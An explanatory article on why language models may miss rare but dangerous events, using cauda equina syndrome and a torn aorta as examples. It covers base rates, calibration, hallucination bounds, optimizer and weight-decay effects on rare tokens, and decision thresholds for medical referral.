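# Why language models can miss rare, high-stakes events: theory, evidence and corrections

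## Base rates, sensitivity and what counts as a rare event

Large language models learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Critics argue that this makes them favour what is common and so miss events that are rare but dangerous. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to training, in which frequent facts produce a strong, steady learning signal and infrequent ones produce a weak, erratic signal that later updates can overwrite.

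Low back pain, for example, is usually harmless, but occasionally the cause is cauda equina syndrome, in which something (most often a slipped disc) presses on the nerve roots at the base of the spine. Surgeons then aim to operate within 48 hours to prevent permanent damage. *Association between chiropractic spinal manipulation and cauda equina syndrome in adults* (Trager, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) followed two matched groups of 67,220 American adults with low back pain. Within three months, the syndrome appeared in 0.07% of one group and 0.11% of the other, or about 1 patient in 1,000. Early symptoms seldom reveal it. *Chiropractic spinal manipulative therapy versus physical therapist‐led exercise* (Trager, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that mild symptoms such as back pain can come first for a median of 30 days, and that only 27% of patients have lost bladder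 or bowel function when they first seek help. Someone who types "my lower back has hurt for two weeks" into a chatbot is almost certainly fine, but critics worry about the one person in a thousand who is not.

### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty grows as this probability falls, from 0.7 at one half to 6.9 at one in a thousand. Over a long text, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a sentence ends in "harmless" 999 times and in "an emergency" once, the probabilities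 that minimize the average penalty are 99.9% and 0.1%.

A program writes an answer by picking one token, appending it and repeating. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) therefore write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The rule for picking tokens, called decoding, matters a good deal because a rule that always picks the most likely token would write "harmless" every time. Developers also train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so a finished chatbot no longer purely predicts web text.

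### How much an alarm is worth

Medicine has standard terms for judging how well a blood test, a nurse or a chatbot separates emergencies from harmless cases. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a population that has the condition. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that do not set one off. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the condition occurs, so that about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk have the condition.

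The positive predictive value follows from the other quantities by Bayes' rule. Write $E$ for the emergency and $+$ for an alarm. The probability that both occur is $P(+)\,P(E \mid +)$, and it is also $P(E)\,P(+ \mid E)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $P(+)$ gives

$$P(E \mid +) = \frac{P(E)\,P(+ \mid E)}{P(+)}.$$

Alarms come from patients with the emergency and from patients without it. With base rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, then, $P(+) = bs + (1-b)(1-c)$, and

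$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)(1-c)}.$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 back-pain patients has an emergency, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 100,000 patients, there are 100 emergencies, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless cases, or 4,995. So 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%. The table compares this detector with a rule that calls every case harmless.

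| Among 100,000 patients | Detector | "Always harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 0 |
| Correct alarms, as a share of all alarms | 1.8% | no alarms |
| Correct verdicts, as a share of all patients (accuracy) | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The rule that misses every emergency has the higher accuracy because nearly all cases are harmless. Calibration does not help either, because a program that gives each of these patients a risk of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell them apart.

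The detector can still be useful even though only 1.8% of its alarms are correct. An alarm raises a patient's estimated risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 57, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 9,500. Whether 1 in 57 justifies an urgent scan depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

TheE share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, repeat an example from Germany's public health institute about a rapid COVID-19 test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If 0.05% of people have the infection, 2.0% of positive results are correct, compared with 81.6% if 10% have it. People often get such problems wrong, so a model's mistakes on them may not be peculiar to machines. Hefter and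 colleagues gave eight of these problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, and between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong. On a score that weighted answers by confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students.

Averages of other kinds hide rare disasters just as accuracy does. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* illustrates this with two sets of scores, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 1, 1, 9, 9, whose means are equal. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) therefore also compares the worst scores, and there the models came out ahead of the doctors: 22% of the hospital ward's own diagnoses fell into the band for severe risk, against at most 11% for each of the six best models. (After the researchers recalibrated the scores, the share was below 3% for the ward and for every model, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the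 scale.)

### Three meanings of "rare"

Official definitions of "rare" differ. Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026) quotes the European Commission's scale for drug labels, on which a "rare" side effect affects up to 1 person in 1,000, and the American definition of a rare disease as one with fewer than 200,000 patients in the country. Both definitions concern how often something happens, but research on language models also uses "rare" for things that texts seldom mention and for outputs that a model seldom produces.

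How often something appears in text can differ greatly from how often it occurs in the world. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, took medical abbreviations from hospital discharge notes and estimated how many documents in public training collections use them in the same sense. "HKS", for the heel-knee-shin test, occurs 6,457 times in the notes but in an estimated one document in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte collection. "GBM", for the brain cancer glioblastoma, occurs 1,824 times in the notes but in an estimated 204,479 Dolma documents. A model's training data could therefore mention an uncommon cancer far more often than a routine examination. People tend to write about what is striking, which researchers call reporting bias, so a dangerous event may well receive more text than its frequency would suggest. Cauda equina syndrome is plausibly an example, because it has led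 to many lawsuits.

The two kinds of rarity also often occur together, which makes it hard to say which one causes a failure. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sorted patients by how common their diseases are and found that small language models did far worse on the rarest. But the less rare diseases in their data were also the famous ones, and one of them, neurofibromatosis type 1, supplied 405 of the 1,167 cases. When they compared diseases with equal numbers of published cases in their collection, 95% of the gap per disease remained, which suggests that fame does not fully explain it. However, the number of cases in one collection is only a stand-in for exposure during training, and they do not claim to have separated the two kinds of rarity. They also cite a study in which another group found that performance did not decline as diseases became rarer and attributed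 the differences to mentions in the medical literature.

Models might be expected to do relatively well on rare diseases because they can learn from every published report. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* notes that most doctors see only a few cases of such a disease in a career.

An output's rarity depends on how often the model produces it. Dorman and colleagues note that a freshly trained model often produces undesirable text, and that later training makes such text improbable without removing it. Suppose a chatbot tells one back-pain patient in a million to ignore numbness between the legs. A test of 10,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of missing this answer, yet 50 million conversations would produce it about fifty times. The same concern about failures at the scale of deployment motivates *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event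 Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). The bad answer is rare even if the question is common and the correct advice appears throughout the training text. Conversely, if a model mentioned cauda equina syndrome to every back-pain patient, the warning would be a common output even though the condition is rare.

### Two ways to misuse a base rate

A patient's base rate depends on which group the patient belongs to, and new evidence can change that group. About 1% of headaches in emergency departments come from subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, according to *Subarachnoid hemorrhage in the emergency department*. In *Sudden severe headache in the emergency department*, Sjulstad, Brekke and colleagues found it in 9.9% of 588 patients whose headache was both sudden and severe. The comparison is rough because the settings differ, but a sudden onset seems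 to raise the risk about tenfold.

In Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence occurs with the condition than without it. For the detector above, the ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999. Someone can go wrong by ignoring the starting odds or by barely adjusting them for the evidence.

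Psychologists use the term base-rate neglect for ignoring the starting odds, an idea that *CogBias* (2026) traces to work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1973. *DIAG* (2026) gives an example from a language model. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's items, with a 5% defect rate, and machine B makes the other 40%, with a 3% defect rate. Asked how likely it is that a defective item came from A, the model compared only the defect rates and answered 5/8. The correct answer is 5/7, so the error is modest. But if A made only 1% of the items, the same shortcut would still give 5/8, or 62.5%, when the correct answer would be 1.7%. A model that makes this mistake with rare emergencies overestimates their likelihood and raises false alarms.

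The opposite mistake, ignoring strong evidence because the base rate is low, produces misses. Suppose the back-pain patient adds that she cannot pass urine and feels numb between the legs. Suppose also that this combination is 500 times as common in patients with cauda equina syndrome as in other patients with back pain (an invented figure). The odds rise from 1 to 999 to 500 to 999, a probability of about one in three. A chatbot that still answers "back pain is nearly always harmless" is making this mistake, even though its base rate is correct.

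Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave a model intensive-care records and asked it to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within a day. They kept the current evidence fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new answer by 26.2 percentage points on average. Some movement is reasonable, since a Bayesian would also start from the earlier figure if it carried information, and an earlier estimate for one patient is not quite a base rate. But the experiment shows that an arbitrary number can change the answer substantially. The model also responded more to strong evidence of worsening, which raised the estimated risk by 45 points, than to matching evidence of improvement, which lowered it by 26.

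In a much simpler setting, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models shown sequences of biased coin flips updated their probability estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They deviated from it mainly because their starting probabilities were poor.

The right remedy depends on which mistake a model makes. Telling a model to remember how rare emergencies are would reduce false alarms from base-rate neglect, but it would worsen the errors of a model that already discounts strong evidence.

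### Where an event can be lost

A chatbot may fail to warn the patient because its training text contained too little about cauda equina syndrome for the model to learn which symptoms point to it. Researchers can test for this gap in knowledge by asking the model about the fact directly, counting how often the training text mentions it, or training small models on text they control. Later steps can't fill the gap unless they bring in outside information. Jiang and colleagues quantify this limit. If a system's first-ranked diagnosis is right in 4.6% of cases, and clinicians accept only the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence, then at most 46% of the accepted answers can be right, however good the confidence score.

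A model can also have learned a fact but still assign the event too low a probability in a particular case. *MoBayes* (2026) attributes a language model's poor accuracy on the rarest third of 49 diseases to its giving too much probability to diseases that appear more often in medical text. The drop in accuracy alone does not establish this cause, which would have to be tested by comparing the model's probabilities with known frequencies. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) comes closer to separating knowledge from its use. The models it tested averaged 86% on checks of the underlying knowledge about risk, but all scored below 27% on questions that required them to weigh how likely and how severe the possible harms were. In one failure, a model never listed pneumonia as a possibility.

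A model can estimate a rare event's probability accurately and still leave the event out of its answer. An assistant that names only the most likely diagnosis will always omit an emergency with a 2% probability. Badhe and colleagues note that some decoding rules discard improbable tokens before choosing one. Models can also answer too early or too late. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86% once they had sufficient evidence. But one small model, Qwen3-8B, answered before that point in 99.1% of cases, and larger models often waited too long or never answered.

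Tests with vignettes, which are written patient cases, record the model's final answer. One study tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, this way with simulated emergencies. Such tests can show that a model missed an emergency, but not whether it lacked knowledge, misjudged the probability or chose the wrong response. They also usually contain a far higher share of emergencies than a clinic sees, so the share of alarms that are correct in the test does not apply to ordinary use.

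Even when the model handles an event correctly, the rest of the system can miss it. A patient may not mention a symptom such as numbness, or a nurse who has seen 55 false alarms for each true one may stop reading the alerts. An event can also be missed because of how a product uses the model's output. Stanford HAI's *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky* describes models that generate plausible future timelines for a patient, which hospitals may be tempted to treat as forecasts. If a product samples ten timelines and counts the emergencies, an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 will be absent from all ten about 99% of the time.

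Only studies of systems in use with real patients can detect failures of this last kind. These studies also observe the true base rate, but they may include few or no cases of a rare event. Trager and colleagues (2024) mention a study of 7,221 people who saw chiropractors about new back pain. None met the criteria for cauda equina syndrome, so testing a chatbot on those patients could not have measured its sensitivity to the condition.

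## Theory: what training on text does to rare words and facts

The average training penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, for rare tokens as well as common ones. Badhe and colleagues blame training for the loss of rare facts, but if models give rare things too little probability, the cause must lie in how real training falls short of that optimum.

### What the penalty rewards

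Take a single context, such as "The doctor said my back pain was". Let $q_i$ be the true frequency with which token $i$ comes next, and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives it. The average penalty in this context, which researchers call the cross-entropy, is

$$L(p) = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i.$$

Even a model that used the true frequencies would pay $L(q)$, because text is never fully predictable. Any other model pays an extra

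$$L(p) - L(q) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

This extra cost, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, can't be negative. The proof needs only the fact that $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Putting $x = p_i/q_i$ gives

$$\sum_i q_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i q_i = 0,$$

since both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The left side is the extra cost with its sign reversed, so the extra cost is zero when $p_i = q_i$ for every token and positive otherwise. Nothing here depends on how large $q_i$ is. A model that rounded a rare token down to zero would pay an infinite penalty the first time the token turned up.

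The result also holds for whole texts because predicting tokens and modelling documents are the same objective, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A model at the optimum gives a warning the right total probability, summed over all the ways to phrase it.

But the pressure towards this optimum is weak when an event is rare. Suppose "an emergency" comes next in 1 case in 1,000 and the model gives it 1 in 10,000. The extra cost is

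$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999} \approx 0.0023 - 0.0009 = 0.0014$$

nats per prediction (the nat is the unit of penalty when the logarithms are natural). For comparison, the small models that Kim (2025) trained for *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* had an average penalty of about 3.1 nats. The extra cost also arises only where this context occurs. If that is one prediction in a million, fixing the error lowers the overall average by about 1.4 billionths of a nat. The opposite error costs more: a model that gave the emergency 1 in 100 would pay 0.0067 nats, nearly five times as much. So a model that is bound to be wrong by a factor of ten loses less by guessing low.

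Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training should correct a model's miscalibration when the correction is easy to learn. For example, if a model is 70% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce the training loss. They sampled 50 answers to each of many mathematics and trivia questions and grouped the answers by meaning. Base models, which are trained only on next-token prediction, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. However, the tests cover only the most probable answer. For a rare event, correcting the probability would reduce the loss by only about a thousandth of a nat, so the argument is much weaker.

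### Facts that appear only once

Training uses a finite sample of text, and every sample leaves things out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the probability that the next item will be new, which statisticians call the missing mass. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. It divides the number of items that have appeared exactly once by the size of the sample.

The reason is short. Suppose a text contains $n$ independent statements, and each is statement $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Statement $i$ appears exactly once with probability $n\pi_i(1-\pi_i)^{n-1}$. Summing over all possible statements and dividing by $n$ gives the expected share of one-time statements,

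$$\sum_i \pi_i (1-\pi_i)^{n-1}.$$

$(1-\pi_i)^{n-1}$ is also the chance that statement $i$ is absent from a sample of $n-1$ statements. The same sum is therefore the expected missing mass after $n-1$ statements, which for a large sample is nearly the same as after $n$.

Kalai and Vempala apply this to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a training text states 10,000 birthdays, counting repeats, and 2,000 of them belong to people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday is not in the text. A calibrated model makes such statements about as often as the source does, but nothing in its training text indicates which of the 365 dates is correct, so nearly all of these statements are false. The rate of invented facts should therefore be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only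 once in the training text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Let $s$ be the singleton rate, meaning the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Let $m$ be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and let $\delta$ measure miscalibration. With at least 99% probability,

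$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is $0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015$, or 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.90, so the bound is negative and tells us nothing about the error rate. The paper also proves that some calibrated method has an error rate of at most about $s$, so for large $N$ the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated method can achieve.

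A calibrated model gives about the right total probability to facts absent from its training text, but spreads it over plausible inventions. If a person's birthday never appeared in the text, the model gives the true date a probability of about 1/365, when it should be nearly 1, and gives the rest to false dates. Critics describe a different failure, in which the model replaces rare facts with common ones. A model can avoid inventing facts by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything.

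In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found the predicted pattern, with invented facts rising roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made calibration worse and in some cases halved the inventions, which fits the theory. (Trials of reweighted training come later.)

More text helps less than one might expect. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calculates how much probability belongs to tokens that have appeared exactly once when frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. The amount shrinks slowly as the sample grows, because a larger sample keeps turning up new rare items. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that no amount of data would eliminate the problem as long as the model gives some probability to statements outside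 its training data. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound had left this question open, because that bound weakens as the text grows.

These theorems make the strong assumption that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption does not hold in medicine, where a reader who knows what the nerves at the base of the spine do can work out that pressure on them might cause numbness between the legs. Kalai and Vempala say that there is no statistical reason for models to invent facts that follow rules, or facts that tend to appear more than once. The warning signs of cauda equina syndrome are in textbooks, leaflets and court cases, so the singleton bound barely applies to them. It would apply better to a drug reaction known from a single case report.

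In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) tested more directly whether models underestimate the probability of rare sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a model on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 further sentences. The new models gave these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. The error shrank as the training data increased to 30 million sentences, but it levelled off above zero.

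Part of this result was inevitable. Averaged over sentences from the true language, the model's log probability minus the true log probability equals the negative KL divergence, which is below zero for any imperfect model, so such a model underestimates on average. Longer sentences also tend to be both rarer and more error-prone, since errors add up over tokens. The more informative finding is that the probability rare sentences lost in this experiment went to nonsense. When LeBrun and colleagues scrambled sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, the model gave the results too much probability. They did not find that common sentences had gained the lost probability.

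### An optimizer that favours small pushes

Training changes a model in small steps. Each step uses a batch of text to calculate the gradient, which is how the penalty would change with each of the model's internal numbers. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust those numbers. They include a score for each token, called its logit, and raising the logit raises the token's probability. If token $i$ is missing from a batch, the gradient for its logit is $p_i$, which gives a small push down. If it appears once among the $B$ tokens of the batch, the gradient is $p_i - 1/B$, which for a rare token gives a much larger push up. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, adds up these pushes, and they balance when $p_i$ equals the token's true frequency $q_i$.

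Most language models, however, train with Adam or one of its relatives, which divide each push by the recent typical size of the gradient for that number. They track this size with a running average of squared gradients,

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2,$$

and divide by $\sqrt{v_t}$. The setting $\beta_2$ controls how long the average remembers, roughly $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, which is 20 steps at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999.

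*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that this division upsets the balance. When a rare token appears, its large gradient enters $v_t$ at once, so the optimizer shrinks the upward push. During the long gap before the token appears again, $v_t$ decays, and the optimizer divides the small downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers. For example, suppose a token appears once every 100 batches, its predicted probability starts at its true frequency, and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. By Kar's formulas, the single upward push moves the logit by about 4.5 times the learning rate (the step size), while the 99 downward pushes together move it by about 20 times the learning rate. The token's probability therefore sinks until the upward push matches the total downward push. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks both equally.

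How far the probability sinks depends on the gap between appearances compared with the optimizer's memory. Kar calls this ratio $\kappa$:

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{q_i B}, \qquad \frac{\text{final probability}}{\text{true frequency}} \approx \frac{\kappa}{2\left(e^{\kappa/2}-1\right)}.$$

The formula assumes that the token appears at long, regular intervals. At $\kappa = 0.1$ the token ends with 97.5% of its true frequency, at $\kappa = 1$ with 77%, and at $\kappa = 10$ with 3.4%.

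The frequency at which $\kappa = 1$ is $(1-\beta_2)/B$, where $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch. Kar gives an example with $B = 4{,}096$, in which $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for every token rarer than about 1 in 82,000, which would cover much of a vocabulary. But Kar notes that batches in the main phase of training contain millions of tokens, and a batch a thousand times larger lowers the threshold frequency a thousandfold.

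| Tokens per batch | $\beta_2$ | $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for tokens rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 1 in 82,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.999 | 1 in 4.1 million |
| 4 million | 0.95 | 1 in 80 million |
| 4 million | 0.999 | 1 in 4 billion |

With 4 million tokens per batch, few tokens in a normal vocabulary are rare enough to be affected much. Even a token at the threshold of 1 in 80 million would appear more than 60,000 times in a training text of 5 trillion tokens. The effect is more plausible in fine-tuning, later training on smaller, specialized sets of text, because batches are often small. Kar expects that a substantial fraction of the vocabulary can fall below the threshold during fine-tuning.

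Kar tested the prediction by training a small network on an artificial language of 2,048 tokens with known probabilities, using batches of 256. Tokens counted as rare if they were expected less than once in 20 batches. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the network trained with Adam gave rare tokens about 7% of their true probability on a geometric average, well below the 20% that the formula predicted. Random variation in the gaps between a token's appearances probably explains the difference, since its predicted probability falls disproportionately far during an unusually long gap. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, rare tokens got 94% of their true probability. Stochastic gradient descent, which should have no bias, reached only 80% because its training was incomplete, so the test cannot detect small effects. Tokens expected at least once per batch got roughly their true probability under every optimizer. Nobody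 has yet measured the effect in a large language model.

Kar's finding is compatible with earlier work that seems to point the other way. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that plain gradient descent learns infrequent words slowly and that Adam has less of this problem. They studied how fast the penalty falls, while Kar studied where the probability finally settles. Speed matters too, since real training stops at some point. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn rare tokens substantially later than common ones, so stopping early would hurt the rare ones most.

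Kar's suggested remedies include larger batches and a higher $\beta_2$, which gives Adam a longer memory. But *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) shows in a simple model that, with a longer memory, a rare large gradient stays in the divisor for many steps and slows progress towards the optimum. A newer optimizer, Muon, might avoid some of these problems. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon learns rare classes more evenly than Adam does. But developers usually use Muon for a model's inner layers, as Kar notes, and keep a version of Adam for the output layer, where the bias arises.

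According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), the output layer also removes more than 95% of the gradient's size during backpropagation, which can make even some trivial patterns unlearnable. So a model can miss the optimum for reasons unrelated to Adam's divisor.

### Weight decay and misleading averages

Developers also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the model's internal numbers slightly at every step to keep training stable. Common tokens appear in almost every batch, so their gradients quickly restore what the shrinking removes, while rare tokens provide such gradients only occasionally.

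*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024) measured the consequences by training models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews and calculating the penalty in two ways. The usual average counts every prediction equally, so common tokens dominate it. The second method averages the penalty for each distinct token, then averages those results, so a token that appears three times counts as much as "the".

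| Weight decay | Usual average penalty (nats) | Token-balanced penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Raising weight decay from 0 to 1.0 added only 0.017 nats to the usual average, while the balanced penalty more than doubled. A developer who tracked only the usual average could easily miss the damage.

But the damage was modest. A penalty of 0.163 nats corresponds to a probability of about 85% for the correct token, against 94% without weight decay. Both probabilities are high because the researchers measured the penalty on reviews the models had trained on many times and largely memorized. The result therefore shows how well models memorize rare tokens, but is little evidence of how well they predict them in new text. The harm also came mostly at high weight decay. At 0.1, the value Kim used, the balanced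 penalty in Pinto and colleagues' experiment rose by only 6%.

Pinto and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In a simplified model with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the size of the weights and internal representations, the optimum ignores any token that appears fewer than about $\lambda^2 N^2$ times in $N$ predictions. With $\lambda = 0.00001$ and a million predictions, the threshold is about 100 appearances. Even perfect training would not correct this neglect, because it is part of the optimum. But the proof requires internal representations with at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and language models usually have far fewer. The proof also assumes a direct penalty on large weights, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step.

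The effect is most extreme for tokens that never appear in training. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) examined OLMoE, an open model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens. For 250 of the 251 tokens that never appeared, weight decay had shrunk the numbers that represent the token as input to a few trillionths. Developers can avoid this by exempting those numbers from weight decay, as the makers of OLMo 2 did. Removing weight decay from the whole model could do harm. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that more weight decay makes a base model easier to improve in later training, sometimes even when the base model looks worse.

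The average penalty can also fall while predictions of rare words get worse. Kim increased the vocabulary of a small model from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens while keeping the training text the same. The average penalty fell from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, but the penalty on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.18 to 13.40 nats, which means their typical probability fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. The 2,500 most common words make up nearly 75% of the total penalty, so small gains on them outweighed large losses on rare words.

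### From rare tokens to rare events

Kar's and Pinto's results concern rare tokens, but handling a dangerous situation seldom depends on those. A patient might write, in ordinary words, "My back has hurt for two weeks and today I feel numb when I sit down." If "numb" made up one token in 200,000, a batch of 4 million tokens would contain it about 20 times, so training would never go long enough without the word for its probability to fall. The words the chatbot needs for its reply, such as "hospital" and "today", are probably even more common.

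Technical names are rarer, but tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) usually split uncommon words into pieces that also occur elsewhere. The tokenizer that Pinto and colleagues used even split "vulnerable" into "v", "ulner" and "able". A rare token can also be a fragment of a harmless word, an odd spelling or a surname. A model could therefore handle rare tokens badly and emergencies well, or the reverse.

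The patient's message is rare in its combination of words. LeBrun and colleagues' result is closer to this case, because their rare sentences could consist entirely of common tokens. But the patient has already written the message, so the chatbot only needs the probability of a warning given that message. That probability equals the probability of the message and the warning together divided by the probability of the message alone. If a model underestimates both by the same factor, the errors cancel and the warning's probability is correct. Whether they cancel depends on whether the model has learned what numbness means alongside back pain, which it may have done from many texts that share no sentence with the patient's.

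A long tail of rare items in the training data may help a model learn from examples in its prompt. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small models to label handwritten characters. When some characters were far more common than others, the models never memorized the rare ones and did no better than chance on them. But training on a large number of rarely seen characters made the models better at learning new labels from examples in the prompt. If this carries over to language, a model that has not memorized a rare condition could still use a description of it in the prompt. The experiment does not show whether the model would recall the condition without one.

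The theory shows that training a base model to predict the next token does not in itself favour common words and facts over rare ones, but corrects errors in rare probabilities only very weakly. It also gives good reason to expect the model to invent answers about facts that follow no pattern and appear only once in the training text. It does not show that a model will miss a well-documented emergency described in everyday words. Even a perfectly trained model could still give wrong medical probabilities, because it would match how often things appear in text, and texts over-report some events and under-report others.

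Most people use chatbots rather than base models. The later training that produces a chatbot often aims at high ratings or correct answers instead of accurate token probabilities, and when it does, the argument from cross-entropy no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one with further training on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version with additional training on people's preferences between answers was significantly miscalibrated. When the chatbot-style models they tested were miscalibrated, they were usually overconfident in the most likely answer.

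That overconfidence could lower the probability a model gives to rare dangers, whatever words describe them. If a chatbot gives muscle strain a probability of 95% when 85% would be right, all the other causes, including emergencies, together get 5% instead of 15%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this overconfidence on trivia and mathematics questions but did not examine how models divided the remaining probability among the less likely answers.

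## Theory: how choosing the likeliest answer hides a rare danger

A chatbot can miss a rare danger even if all its probabilities are correct. Suppose a man writes that his chest has hurt since this morning. Given his message, there is a 3% chance that he has a torn aorta (the body's main artery) and a 97% chance that the cause is harmless, and the model has learned both probabilities exactly. These figures are invented, and the example treats all harmless causes as one. A torn aorta can kill within hours, whereas an unnecessary hospital visit means a lost evening and a scan.

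### When a small probability justifies action

Let $p$ be the probability of an emergency, $C_M$ the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Telling the man to stay at home is a mistake only if he has the emergency, so its expected cost is $p\,C_M$. Sending him to hospital is a mistake only if he does not, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_F$. Referral is the better choice when $(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M$, which rearranges to

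$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The man's 3% is above it, so the chatbot should refer him. If we count the harm of one false alarm as 1, the expected harm is 0.03 × 99 = 2.97 for staying at home and 0.97 for referral. If a miss did only ten times as much harm, the threshold would be 9.1% and he should stay at home.

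Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which extends it from treating patients to referring them. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the original version, which gives a value to each of the four combinations of treatment and disease. In this version, the harm of an error is the difference between the results of two actions for the same patient. For a missed torn aorta, $C_M$ is the harm from staying at home minus the harm that would remain after prompt treatment, so $C_M$ would be low for a disease that no hospital could help, however deadly it was.

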